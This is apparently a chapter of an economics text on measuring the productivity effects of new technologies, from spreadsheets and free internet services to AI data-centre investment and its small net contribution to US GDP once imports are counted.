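The firm employs the same staff and machines throughout, so recorded TFP falls by 3.25% and then rises by about 4.4%. True TFP never changes, because in the second year the firm was making an asset instead of selling parts, and the extra $1 million in the third year is the return on that asset. Plotted over time, recorded TFP dips and then climbs above where it started, roughly like the letter J.

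When recorded capital and hours are steady, the error in the TFP growth rate is approximately:

error = (hidden capital's share of income × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)

Early on, hidden investment grows quickly from almost nothing, so the second term is larger and recorded growth is too low. Later, the stock of hidden capital builds up and the first term becomes larger, so recorded growth is too high. If hidden investment and the hidden capital stock both stop growing, the error disappears, even if the firm still spends heavily on training.

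Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate by this method that American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the correction came from software. The widening gap implies that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The economy as a whole had therefore not yet reached the later part of the J-curve, when recorded growth is too high and the gap narrows.

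The theory is most open to criticism here, because anyone can explain a disappointing productivity figure by saying that firms are investing in something nobody can see, and if the payoff doesn't come, that they are still investing. Proponents can now make the same argument about AI. The size of the correction also depends heavily on economists' assumptions. Michael Kiley assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work, and found that hardware had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel, who found that hardware had increased growth, objected that Kiley's model implied that the costs of training and support would fall sharply once the investment boom ended, even though mature computer systems still need constant attention.

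Researchers can test the theory by measuring the hidden investment directly, for example by asking firms how many hours staff spend on training and reorganizing. Firms that report more hours should have a larger dip in productivity and a larger gain later. A dip without a later gain would be evidence against the theory. The studies of the 527 firms and of enterprise software give the theory some support, because they found the later gains in firms' own results without relying on share prices.

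American firms cut their spending on computers and software after 2000, which provided another test of whether reorganizing had been holding back recorded output. If it had, productivity should have kept growing for a while as staff returned to their normal work, and it did grow quickly until about 2004. But firms were also shedding workers after the 2001 recession, which can temporarily raise output per hour even if databases contribute nothing.

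## Spreadsheets: job counts and software prices

Firms used databases to keep records and spreadsheets to make projections. Before 1979, a spreadsheet was a sheet of ledger paper. Accountants filled in its rows and columns by hand, added them up and copied the totals onto larger sheets. In October of that year, Dan Bricklin, a Harvard business student, and the programmer Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, which put the grid on the screen of an Apple II personal computer. A cell could hold a number or a formula that used other cells, and when a user changed a cell, the program recalculated every cell that depended on it.

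Suppose a customer owes $40,000 and pays it off over a year at 15% interest. The first month's interest is $500. At 18% it is $600, which changes the balance at the end of the month and therefore the next month's interest. Changing the rate alters 12 interest charges, 12 balances and a total, and on paper a clerk had to work out and check all 25.

Lotus 1-2-3, which ran on IBM's personal computer, became the best-selling spreadsheet after its release in 1983, and Microsoft's Excel later displaced it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, 1-2-3 finally let accountants throw away their pads of columned paper. An office visitor could have noticed little else missing.

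### Asking "what if"

The journalist Steven Levy interviewed some of the first spreadsheet users for *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (1984). Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses, said that work that used to take him 20 hours now took 15 minutes. Others talked more about the questions they could now ask. Archie Barrett, who worked for a congressional committee on the armed forces, had barely had time to add up a budget before. Now he could see how the total would change if the army ordered more or fewer tanks.

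Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984, for over $250 million. That was less than a hundredth of 1% of national output. Even if every copy had needed a new $3,000 computer, the software and computers together would have come to under a tenth of 1%.

His witnesses were enthusiasts, and several of them sold the software, so their time savings are probably not typical. Some of the gains were also losses for someone else. Dick York, a property investor in California, was negotiating a lease under which he would pay a monthly rent plus a share of his profits. His spreadsheet showed that beyond a certain point a higher rent would reduce his total payment. The landlord had no spreadsheet and did not know this. York profited at the landlord's expense, much as a Buffalo grain trader with early news from New York had profited from traders without it.

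Frankston noticed that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to calculate, so some of the extra calculation may have added little. Some did harm. A Texas oil and gas company lost millions of dollars on an acquisition and traced the errors to a faulty spreadsheet model.

### 400,000 clerks and 600,000 accountants

The most frequently quoted figures about spreadsheets are job counts. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* reports that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, and credits the numbers to NPR's podcast Planet Money. Levy's article inspired the podcast episode, which Kestenbaum and Goldstein (2017) reran two years after its first broadcast. Goldstein (2015), in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, told the same story on the radio without the numbers. Software replaced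 many clerks, but clients then asked accountants many more questions.

Spreadsheets could plausibly increase the demand for accountants, because companies ask for more analysis when calculation is faster. Suppose a company wants 50 financial scenarios a year, and each takes a clerk 20 hours to calculate and an accountant 2 hours to design and interpret. The work takes 1,000 hours of calculation and 100 of accountancy. With a spreadsheet, calculating a scenario takes 15 minutes, and the company now asks for 200. Calculation falls to 50 hours and accountancy rises to 400. The company needs more accountants, although total hours have fallen by more than half.

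It is harder to tell whether this happened nationally. Neither the BBC nor Goldstein names a survey, but the most likely source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of households. The bureau's latest annual figures, in *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, show 1.77 million accountants and auditors and 1.25 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2025. Based on those totals, a gain of 600,000 would mean the number of accountants had grown by about half. But total American employment also grew by about half between 1980 and 2015. The number of accountants may simply have grown in line with total employment, in which case only the fall in clerks needs explaining.

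The timing of that fall makes it harder to attribute to spreadsheets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which starts in 2000, shows the number of full-time clerks falling from 1.11 million that year to 769,000 in 2015, a loss of 343,000. It leaves out part-time and self-employed bookkeepers, so it is not strictly comparable with the podcast's figure. Still, if 400,000 is roughly right for the whole period since 1980, most of the loss came at least two decades after VisiCalc.

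Accounting packages and databases are a more likely explanation than spreadsheets for the change in bookkeeping jobs in those later years. A bookkeeper mainly records transactions, which a spreadsheet does only if someone types them in. An accounting package posts each sale or payment to the right accounts automatically, and a shop's database can send it the sales without any typing.

The count of full-time clerks then fell further, to 657,000 in 2019, before rising to 890,000 in 2025. Part of the rebound may come from a change in how the Bureau classifies occupations. It adopted a new classification in January 2020 without revising earlier years, and the count rose by 84,000 that year. Any comparison of 1980 with 2015 spans at least three such changes, including a major one in 1983.

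Even within one year, the total depends on which jobs count as clerical. The Bureau lists 403,000 billing and posting clerks and 166,000 payroll clerks separately. Including them would bring the number of clerks to 1.82 million, slightly more than the number of accountants. Employers can also move people from one category to the other without changing their work, by retitling a bookkeeper as a staff accountant.

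Nobody knows how many clerks and accountants there would have been without spreadsheets. The economy grew, tax law changed, and after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s Congress required companies to check their financial controls more thoroughly. All of these affected the demand for accountants, and comparing national job counts from before and after spreadsheets cannot separate their effects from that of spreadsheets.

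### Routine tasks across the whole economy

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) made a more systematic comparison in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. (Levy here is the economist Frank Levy, not the journalist.) They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, such as calculating and keeping records, which follow rules a programmer can write down, but make people more productive in tasks that take judgement or persuasion.

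To test this, they combined descriptions of what workers do in each occupation, from the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, with census and survey data on who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998. They then compared industries by how quickly their workers had started using computers. Industries that computerized faster also moved faster out of routine tasks and into non-routine analysis and communication. The relationship was weak in the 1960s, when few workplaces had computers, which makes it less likely that those industries had always been changing in this way.

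This method compares industries with one another, so it has the comparison group that the podcast's figures lack. The economists calculated that the shift in tasks could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would miss because an accountant who stops adding columns and starts advising clients is still counted as one accountant. Economists who study AI and entry-level hiring now use versions of this approach.

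Industries that bought more computers may still have differed in other ways, such as how much work they sent abroad. The comparison also measures all computer use, so it cannot separate spreadsheets from other software, such as payroll programs.

### Paying for Lotus compatibility

Spreadsheet prices are better documented than spreadsheet jobs. *Hedonic Price Indexes for Spreadsheets and an Empirical Test for Network Externalities* (Gandal 1994) uses 91 observations of list prices and features from a trade publisher's yearly reports for 1986 to 1991. It applies the hedonic method that economists had developed for cars, using features such as graphs, windows and linked worksheets instead of wheelbase and engine size. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 15% a year. By Gandal's preferred estimate, a spreadsheet that cost $100 in 1986 would have cost $46 in 1991 for the same quality.

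The ability to exchange files with Lotus 1-2-3 raised a program's price more than any other feature. Its coefficient was 0.66, and e^0.66 is about 1.93, so a compatible program cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise identical incompatible one. Compatible programs may also have been better in ways the reports did not record. In 1986–88 they cost $365 on average, and the others only $80. But Gandal still found a premium among programs that cost less than $200. He had few figures for shops' discounts. In a sample of 25, they ranged from 30 to 50% and were about the same for cheap and expensive programs.

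Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, found that a 1% larger base of existing users was associated with a 0.75% higher price, and that programs that copied the Lotus menus cost 46% more. Between 1987 and 1992 the dollar price of a spreadsheet rose slightly, but by their estimate the quality-adjusted price fell by 16% a year.

A spreadsheet became more useful when a client or colleague got a compatible one, even though the program had not changed, and buyers paid partly for this benefit. Taken at face value, the 0.75% estimate means that doubling the number of users raised what a buyer would pay by about 68%. An index based only on a program's features would leave out this effect.

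Other estimates are fairly close. Mayo and Young (1993), in *Product Strategies for Packaged Software*, found that spreadsheet prices fell 10.4% a year from 1985 to 1992. *Hedonic Price Indexes for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites* found that office suite prices fell 13 to 16% a year from 1984 to 2000.

But most of these studies start too late to include the biggest improvement, the step from ledger paper to VisiCalc. That step came before Gandal's data, and he notes that the design of spreadsheets had hardly changed since 1983. A hedonic index could not have captured the step's value anyway, just as it could not capture the value of a family's first car. Consumer surplus was probably largest at that step. At $25 an hour, the time Jackson saved on one job was worth about $490, almost the $500 that 1-2-3 cost in 1984.

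### From expense to investment

Until October 1999, the US national accounts treated software that a company bought as an intermediate input, like steel or stationery, so a firm's purchase of Lotus 1-2-3 did not raise GDP. The only software counted as investment was software that manufacturers built into equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then reclassified business purchases of software as investment because, as the St. Louis Fed (1999) explained, software provides a service for more than a year. After the change, a $500 copy of 1-2-3 added $500 to GDP.

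BEA revised the figures back to 1959. Parker and Grimm (2000), in *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment*, report that private software investment in 1998 came to $123.4 billion, about 1.4% of GDP. Software accounted for 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points of the economy's average annual growth of about 2.9% in 1989–98. The revision raised recorded growth for the 1990s, although nothing in any office had changed. When Solow made his remark about the computer age in 1987, the statistics he had in mind therefore left out most software, but the omission was far too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

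Spreadsheets are hard to find even in the revised accounts. All packaged software made up 26% of software investment in 1998. The rest was custom software and programs that firms and government agencies wrote for themselves. To estimate the value of in-house programs, BEA counted programmers and systems analysts and assumed that they spent half their time writing new software. It therefore missed the models that accountants and managers built in 1-2-3. A financial model that took an accountant a month to build, and that the firm used for five years, was as much an asset as a program written by the computer department, but BEA counted only the program as investment.

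BEA also had to estimate how fast software prices were falling. For 1985–93, it averaged the yearly changes in a hedonic index for spreadsheets and word processors and a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same version of a program from year to year. The two indexes showed prices falling at very different rates.

| Packaged software prices | 1985 | 1993 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
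| Hedonic index | 100 | 18 | 19% |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 75 | 4% |
| Average used in the accounts | 100 | 39 | 11% |

If firms spent the same amount on software in both years, they bought 5.5 times as much by the hedonic index and 1.3 times as much by the matched-model index. The matched-model index misses improvements that arrive with a new version. The hedonic index may fall too fast, because when features once found only in expensive programs with few sales move into cheap, popular ones, the index still values them at the old high price. Averaging the two indexes was a reasonable compromise, but it had no theoretical basis.

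### Isolating the spreadsheet

No study has isolated the spreadsheet's total effect on output or jobs. As with databases, most surveys of firms covered only computers in general.

A better study would begin with the date each office got its first spreadsheet. Software companies kept registration records, and VisiCalc's first registered owner was Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant. Researchers could match such records to each office's payroll and bills, then compare offices that got spreadsheets early with similar ones that got them late. The delay would need a cause unrelated to how well the office was doing, such as a head office sending computers to its branches in alphabetical order.

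Besides measuring the hours that spreadsheets saved on old work, researchers would need to know whether the new habit of asking "what if" led to better decisions. They could, for example, compare the later profits of acquisitions that companies had modelled first with those of acquisitions they had not.

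## The internet: valuing services that cost nothing

Economists could study spreadsheets through the prices people paid for them, but most people pay nothing for internet search, email or online maps. GDP therefore leaves out most of what these services are worth to them. Facebook still took in about $41 billion in 2017, mainly from advertising, according to *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018). But advertising is an intermediate input for the businesses that buy it, and its price reflects what it is worth to them. That price is a poor guide to what the site is worth to its users.

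The internet's physical traces include undersea cables, phone masts, data centres and the warehouses of online shops. A map of cables shows where people can connect, and the number of warehouses roughly indicates how much shopping has moved online, but neither helps much in valuing a search or an email. The volume of data would also be a misleading measure of value, because one film uses far more data than a year of text messages.

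Economists have tried to estimate consumer surplus, either from the time people spend online or from how much they would have to be paid to give up a service.

### Time as a price

Goolsbee and Klenow (2006), in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, used the time people spend online to estimate how much they benefit from the internet. In their data for 2005, the internet's share of people's time was 30 times its share of their income. An hour online is an hour a person could have spent earning or doing something else, so they valued it using wages. If better-paid people, whose time is worth more, spend nearly as much time online as others, the internet must be hard to replace and the consumer surplus is large. The further their time online falls below that of others, the smaller the surplus.

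A simplified version of the calculation assumes that use falls in a straight line as the cost rises:

consumer surplus = cost of the time spent ÷ (2 × elasticity)

The elasticity here is the percentage by which use falls when its cost rises by 1%. Suppose someone spends 7 hours a week online and values an hour at $20. That time is worth about $7,300 a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, the surplus is about $2,400, and with an elasticity of 3, it is half that.

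Goolsbee and Klenow put the surplus at up to 3% of full income, meaning income plus the value of leisure time, or about $3,000 a year for the median person. The method is weakest for services that save time, because it infers value from time spent. By this measure, finding an address in ten seconds is worth almost nothing, while scrolling through videos all evening out of boredom is worth a great deal.

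### Paying people to stop

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, estimated the surplus more directly by offering people money to give up a service. Each Facebook user in their main experiment chose once between keeping Facebook and leaving it for a month in return for a sum picked at random from twelve between $1 and $1,000. The share of people who refuse at each price gives a demand curve, and the median value is the sum that half would accept.

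To make people answer seriously, the researchers said they would carry out one participant in every 200's choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in exchange for money. The researchers could check remotely whether that person had logged in during the month. Among 2,885 American users in 2016 and 2017, the median value of a month of Facebook was $42.17 (95% confidence interval $32.53 to $54.47). More than a fifth turned down $1,000.

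Researchers could not check whether people really went a year without search engines, so they asked hypothetical questions about broad categories of service. MIT Sloan, the business school where Brynjolfsson and Collis then worked, reported median values of $17,530 a year for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. Together they equal about 70% of the average American's disposable income at the time. Most people could not pay that much for three services, but income does not limit how much they can ask for to give them up.

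The researchers also ran an experiment with real stakes on 426 people at a Dutch university. Anyone chosen to give up a service that required a login had to change the password to a random code, which the researchers kept in a sealed envelope for the month.

| Dutch laboratory, 2017 | Median value of one month |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | €535.73 |
| Facebook | €96.80 |
| Digital maps | €59.16 |
| Instagram | €6.79 |
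| Skype | €0.18 |
| Twitter | €0.00 |

All the participants used WhatsApp, a messaging app, and said they relied on it to reach friends and colleagues. Skype had almost no value to the median participant, although 71% used it, probably because other programs also made video calls. The Twitter figure is zero because only a third of the group had an account. Participants valued a year of maps at about €710, a fraction of the American survey's figure. The two studies differed in their participants, length of time and stakes, and it is unclear which difference mattered most.

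### Adding free services to GDP

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019) proposed a second measure of output that would include the benefits of free services (hence the B). The simpler version adds to the country's GDP the amount users would need to be paid to give up a free service, then corrects for inflation as usual.

Facebook started in 2004, so the total for 2003 is American GDP alone, $11.51 trillion. In 2017 Facebook had 202 million users, and at $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, for each of them, it adds $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion. After inflation, the total grew by 29.5% from 2003 to 2017, while GDP alone grew by 28.8%, so Facebook added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

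The other version tries to include the gain from having the service at all, which a hedonic index could not do for a family's first car. It treats 2003 as a year in which Facebook existed but cost so much that nobody used it. The lowest price that would have kept everyone away is called the reservation price, and the surplus is roughly:

gain per user = ½ × (reservation price − value of a year's use to the median user)

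Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a reservation price for Facebook of $2,152 in 2003 dollars, or about $2,792 in 2017 dollars. The gain per user is then ½ × ($2,792 − $506), or $1,143, and Facebook adds 0.11 percentage points a year to growth.

The result depends heavily on the reservation price for Facebook, which nobody has ever observed. The researchers estimated it by drawing a straight line through the shares of people refusing each offer, leaving out the offers of $1 and $1,000. Including those two would have raised the estimate to $8,126 and made the surplus more than four times as large. A rule of thumb from earlier work on breakfast cereals would have given a reservation price of only $780.

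The abstract of the version published in 2025, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025), attributes a much larger 0.63 points a year to better smartphones. The researchers had asked people in a Dutch laboratory to value their phone cameras. They have since applied the choice method to AI chatbots, and *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a surplus of $172 billion a year in the United States.

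### How far to trust the values

Corrigan and colleagues used auctions to ask nearly the same question about Facebook. In each session, people named the sum they would need to deactivate their account. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid. Because the winner's own bid did not set the payment, asking for more than they needed could only make people lose the auction, so their best strategy was to bid honestly.

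| Value of a year of Facebook | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Choice experiment, one month × 12 | $506 | not estimated |
| Auction for one week, students, scaled up to a year | $676 | $1,908 |
| Auction for a full year, students | $200 | $2,076 |
| Auction for a full year, local residents | $100 | $1,139 |
| Auction for a full year, online workers | $100 | $1,921 |

The full-year auction figures exclude people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000. Counting them as people who value Facebook highly raises the three medians to $600, $200 and $200.

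The means are far above the medians because a few people asked for very large sums. In the one-week auction the median bid was $15, but one student's bid of $1,500 raised the average for 122 people from about $27 to $39. Estimating a national total requires the mean, because the total is the sum of everyone's values, so the estimate depends on a few answers that may not be serious. GDP-B multiplies the median by the number of users, which makes it less sensitive to extreme answers but assumes that every user has the median value. Corrigan and colleagues' lowest mean implies that Facebook was worth over $240 billion a year to Americans, more than twice the $102 billion in the GDP-B calculation.

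People also tend to ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Defenders of the method reply that users already have these services, so the compensation they would need is the right measure. That is reasonable for measuring what someone would lose tomorrow, but less so for measuring how much better off the internet has made people since 2003. A person who loses WhatsApp for a month is cut off from friends who still use it, but if they had all lost it, they would have agreed on another app. Scaled up to ten million Dutch users, the students' answers imply that WhatsApp alone added 4.1 percentage points a year to growth, which is hard to believe of one messaging app.

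GDP already includes some of the benefit. *Consumer surplus from the internet, revisited* (2011), an earlier post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that GDP captures the gain when someone finds a job online, and what people spend on smartphones.

A more damaging objection is that some people use a service only because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram. Suppose a student would want $50 to leave TikTok while her classmates stay, because she would miss their jokes and plans, but would pay $20 to have the whole class leave. The usual experiment would count TikTok as a $50 benefit to her, even though she would rather it did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues found that both platforms had positive value by the standard measure but negative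 value once they counted the harm to people who stay off them.

Any GDP-B estimate for a social network could therefore have the wrong sign, at least for students. The objection is much weaker for search engines and maps, because a person without a map app is no worse off when a neighbour has one.

### Faster connections for firms

Firms also use the internet, and their gains do show up in GDP. Economists have measured these gains by comparing places that got fast connections at different times.

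Norway's government had limited money for broadband access points in the early 2000s, so some municipalities got them years before others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*. They found that broadband in firms raised the wages and productivity of skilled workers and lowered those of unskilled workers. They also found signs that it helped skilled workers with abstract, non-routine tasks and took over routine ones, much as computers had in American industries. Electrification had nearly the opposite effect, since motors let less skilled workers replace craftsmen.

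Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the undersea cables that reached African coasts around 2010. A new cable sped up connections mainly in places close to the land network that carried its traffic inland. Hjort and Poulsen compared employment in those places with employment a little farther away, before and after a cable arrived, using three datasets covering 12 countries. A person's chance of having a job rose by 3% to 13%, depending on the dataset. Less educated people gained jobs too, although most of the growth was in skilled occupations.

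Hjort and Poulsen found little or no sign that employers had simply moved closer to the cables. The concern is similar to the one that barcode users may have taken orders from other manufacturers. In the countries with data on firms, more firms opened, and firms became more productive and exported more.

The American evidence is more mixed. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) found that wages between 1995 and 2000 grew faster in counties where businesses used advanced internet technology. But the link was strong mainly in counties that were already well off, with large, educated populations and many technology-intensive firms. Internet use accounted for over half of the gap in wage growth between these counties and the rest of the country. This is weaker evidence of cause than the Norwegian or African studies, because outside factors did not stagger the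 technology's arrival and these counties were booming in many ways at once. The researchers called the result a puzzle because people had expected the internet to help remote places catch up.

Like the hydropower studies of electrification, these comparisons measure relative gains and do not give a national total.

### Did free services hide growth after 2004?

American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to the autumn of 2015. The slowdown started before the 2008 financial crisis, while smartphones, social networks and downloadable films were spreading. Several economists argued that much of the slowdown was an illusion.

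The statistics could have gone wrong because more of the value of new products went to users without anyone paying for it, or because price deflators missed more quality improvements than before. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein thought official figures understated productivity growth, perhaps substantially.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Quarterly productivity growth for the whole economy had fallen by about 0.324 percentage points. That fall compounded over the 43 quarters to late 2015, and without it GDP would have been about 15% higher (1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15), which is $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 for every American. To account for the gap, free services would have had to provide that much surplus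 on top of what people already enjoyed in 2004.

Syverson then compared the missing $2.7 trillion with estimates of what the internet was worth. Four studies of what households would pay for broadband gave between $17 billion and $132 billion a year after he updated them to 2015. Goolsbee and Klenow's method gave far more. Syverson valued all 10.8 hours of the average person's daily free time at the after-tax wage of $21.90, added disposable income, and took 3% of the total, or about $3,850 a person. Multiplying by the roughly 222 million more people who had home broadband in 2015 than in 2004 gave $842 billion, still less than a third of the missing amount.

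That calculation overstated the gain by putting a high value on free time and ignoring the benefits people already got from slower dial-up connections in 2004. It also understated the gain, because Syverson applied the same 3% to both years, which made a connection worth no more in 2015 than in 2004, before YouTube and the iPhone. Doubling the value of each 2015 connection would bring the estimate close to $2 trillion, although it is hard to see why that value should have doubled.

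His other evidence does not depend on estimating the value of digital services. Annual productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 rich countries with suitable data, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. If unmeasured digital services were responsible, the slowdown should have been larger where people used them more. But the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband and had no clear link to the size of a country's technology industries.

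Syverson also calculated how much the industries most likely to have produced the missing output would have had to grow. He defined these broadly as computer and electronics makers, computer services, and the whole information sector, from telephone companies to film studios. Their real output grew by 64% in the eleven years after 2004. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their output would have grown almost fivefold.

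National accounts might show free services in another way. If companies pay staff to make things they give away, the country's total income should exceed the recorded value of its output. From 2004 income did exceed output, by about 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap first appeared in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits rather than from labour income, which had fallen.

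Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. They found that statisticians had missed large improvements in computer hardware before 2004 as well as after. America made more of its own hardware in the earlier period, so the errors hid more growth during the boom than afterwards, and correcting them makes the measured slowdown in output per hour larger. They also argued that searching the web at home helps people use their free time better, which benefits them but does not make any business more productive. They judged these gains too small to make up for the slower growth of the market economy.

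The GDP-B figures are a stronger challenge to the sceptics when they include smartphones as well as Facebook. Facebook's contribution of 0.05 to 0.11 points a year is small beside a slowdown of 1.5 points, but smartphones would add 0.63 points, and together they would account for up to half of the slowdown. A fair comparison would make the same adjustment for 1995–2004. Search engines and email, the services with the highest values in the American survey, were already in wide use by 2004, so part of their value would raise growth in the earlier period and make the slowdown larger. Even if Feldstein is right that growth is always understated, the error can explain the slowdown only if it grew. The same condition applied to the slowdown after 1973, and there is little evidence that the error grew after 2004.

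If the slowdown was real, the internet's effect on output may have been modest. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 people would see that its impact on the economy was no greater than the fax machine's. Twenty-five years later he admitted that he had been wrong to expect the internet's growth to peter out, but he thought the productivity figures had vindicated the sceptics. They showed a fairly small and short-lived rise from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. He doubted that the benefits GDP missed were larger than in earlier periods, when it left out falling infant mortality and cleaner air. He was also not sure that broadband had made a bigger difference than the washing machine. About one American household in five had a washing machine around 1920, and nearly all could use one by 1970.

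Krugman's explanation was that most of what people consume is still physical goods or in-person services, which the internet has changed little. This is consistent with the Norwegian and African results, since large gains for some firms and workers can be a small share of national output. But national figures don't measure how slowly the economy would have grown without the internet, and growth could still speed up. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017), Syverson said that electrification had also brought a decade of fast growth, then a slowdown, then a second acceleration. He said of information technology that "we haven't hit our second wave yet."

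## AI in the national accounts: data centres and output that is hard to see

AI leaves a much larger physical trace than the telegraph, the database or the spreadsheet. In 1890 the telegraph poles, wires and instruments in the United States were worth about half of one percent of a year's output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP a year, or $840 billion. What people get from this equipment is difficult to measure, because most of AI's output is hard to see in the national accounts.

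### What companies are building

Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, reports that spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9% from a year earlier. That is still only about 5% of American construction spending. The Census Bureau classes data centres as offices, and they now make up more than two-thirds of private office construction. The office total therefore hides a fall in spending on ordinary offices, from a peak of $72.9 billion in 2020 to $45.9 billion.

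The buildings account for only about an eighth of Furman's $840 billion. Most of the rest is equipment, and spending on it is growing faster than its quantity. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% after inflation, according to the first official estimate (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13.1% rate in that quarter (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Together these figures imply that spending in dollars grew at a rate of about 55%.

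Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recommend watching several investment series together, since each has different gaps:

| Series | Includes things other than AI | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of big technology companies | Amazon's delivery warehouses, for example | Data centres that they lease |
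| Data-centre construction | Data centres for ordinary computing | The equipment inside |
| Business investment in computers | Ordinary office computers | Buildings and networking equipment |

The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, calculates that capital spending by the five biggest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, was equivalent to about 2% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1% a year earlier. But these companies build data centres all over the world, so some of this spending was abroad. At Amazon, the largest spender, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025.

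All these series measure how much use companies expect. A company builds a data centre and fills it with chips before it looks for customers, so a half-used data centre adds as much to investment as a busy one. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the boom to current and expected demand for AI services, but adds that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects that the boom will total $10.3 trillion over 2025–32, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecoms booms. Such forecasts are even further removed from any effect on the people who use AI.

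Some of the new construction has replaced other construction. Furman found that spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power, adjusted for construction costs, fell by 13% in a year. Baker points to businesses that cannot find construction workers because data centres have hired them.

### Why so little of the investment raises GDP

Spending on this scale has added surprisingly little to GDP, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. National accountants calculate GDP as:

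GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a cloud company buys $100 million of servers from a foreign factory, investment and imports each rise by $100 million, and GDP does not change. If it pays an American builder $100 million to construct the data centre building, GDP rises by nearly that much.

To estimate AI's contribution to growth, Soto and colleagues added up the contributions from investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Apart from a small correction, each contribution is:

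contribution to growth = share of GDP in the previous quarter × annualized growth rate

A category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows at a 40% annual rate adds 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. Soto and colleagues then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. The accounts do not separate computers imported by businesses from those bought by households, so they counted only a fraction of these imports, based on the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods. Businesses probably buy a larger fraction of imported computers than that, so the subtraction is probably too small.

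Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualized growth:

| | Before imports | Net imports | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

AI-related investment accounted for about a third of economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a 2.1% rate. But this measure of investment includes all software and power investment, whether or not it is related to AI.

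Imports mattered again in the third quarter, when the economy grew at a 4.3% rate, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, compares the main AI-related items for that quarter and finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, so AI's overall contribution to growth was probably positive.

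Furman estimated how much the boom has enlarged the economy. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–22 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP spent on domestic output. The model's estimate of the total effect is also about 0.3%. In the model, higher interest rates hold back housing and other investment, which offsets some of the extra demand. Households also spend more when share prices rise, and including the rise that came with the boom doubles the effect to 0.6%.

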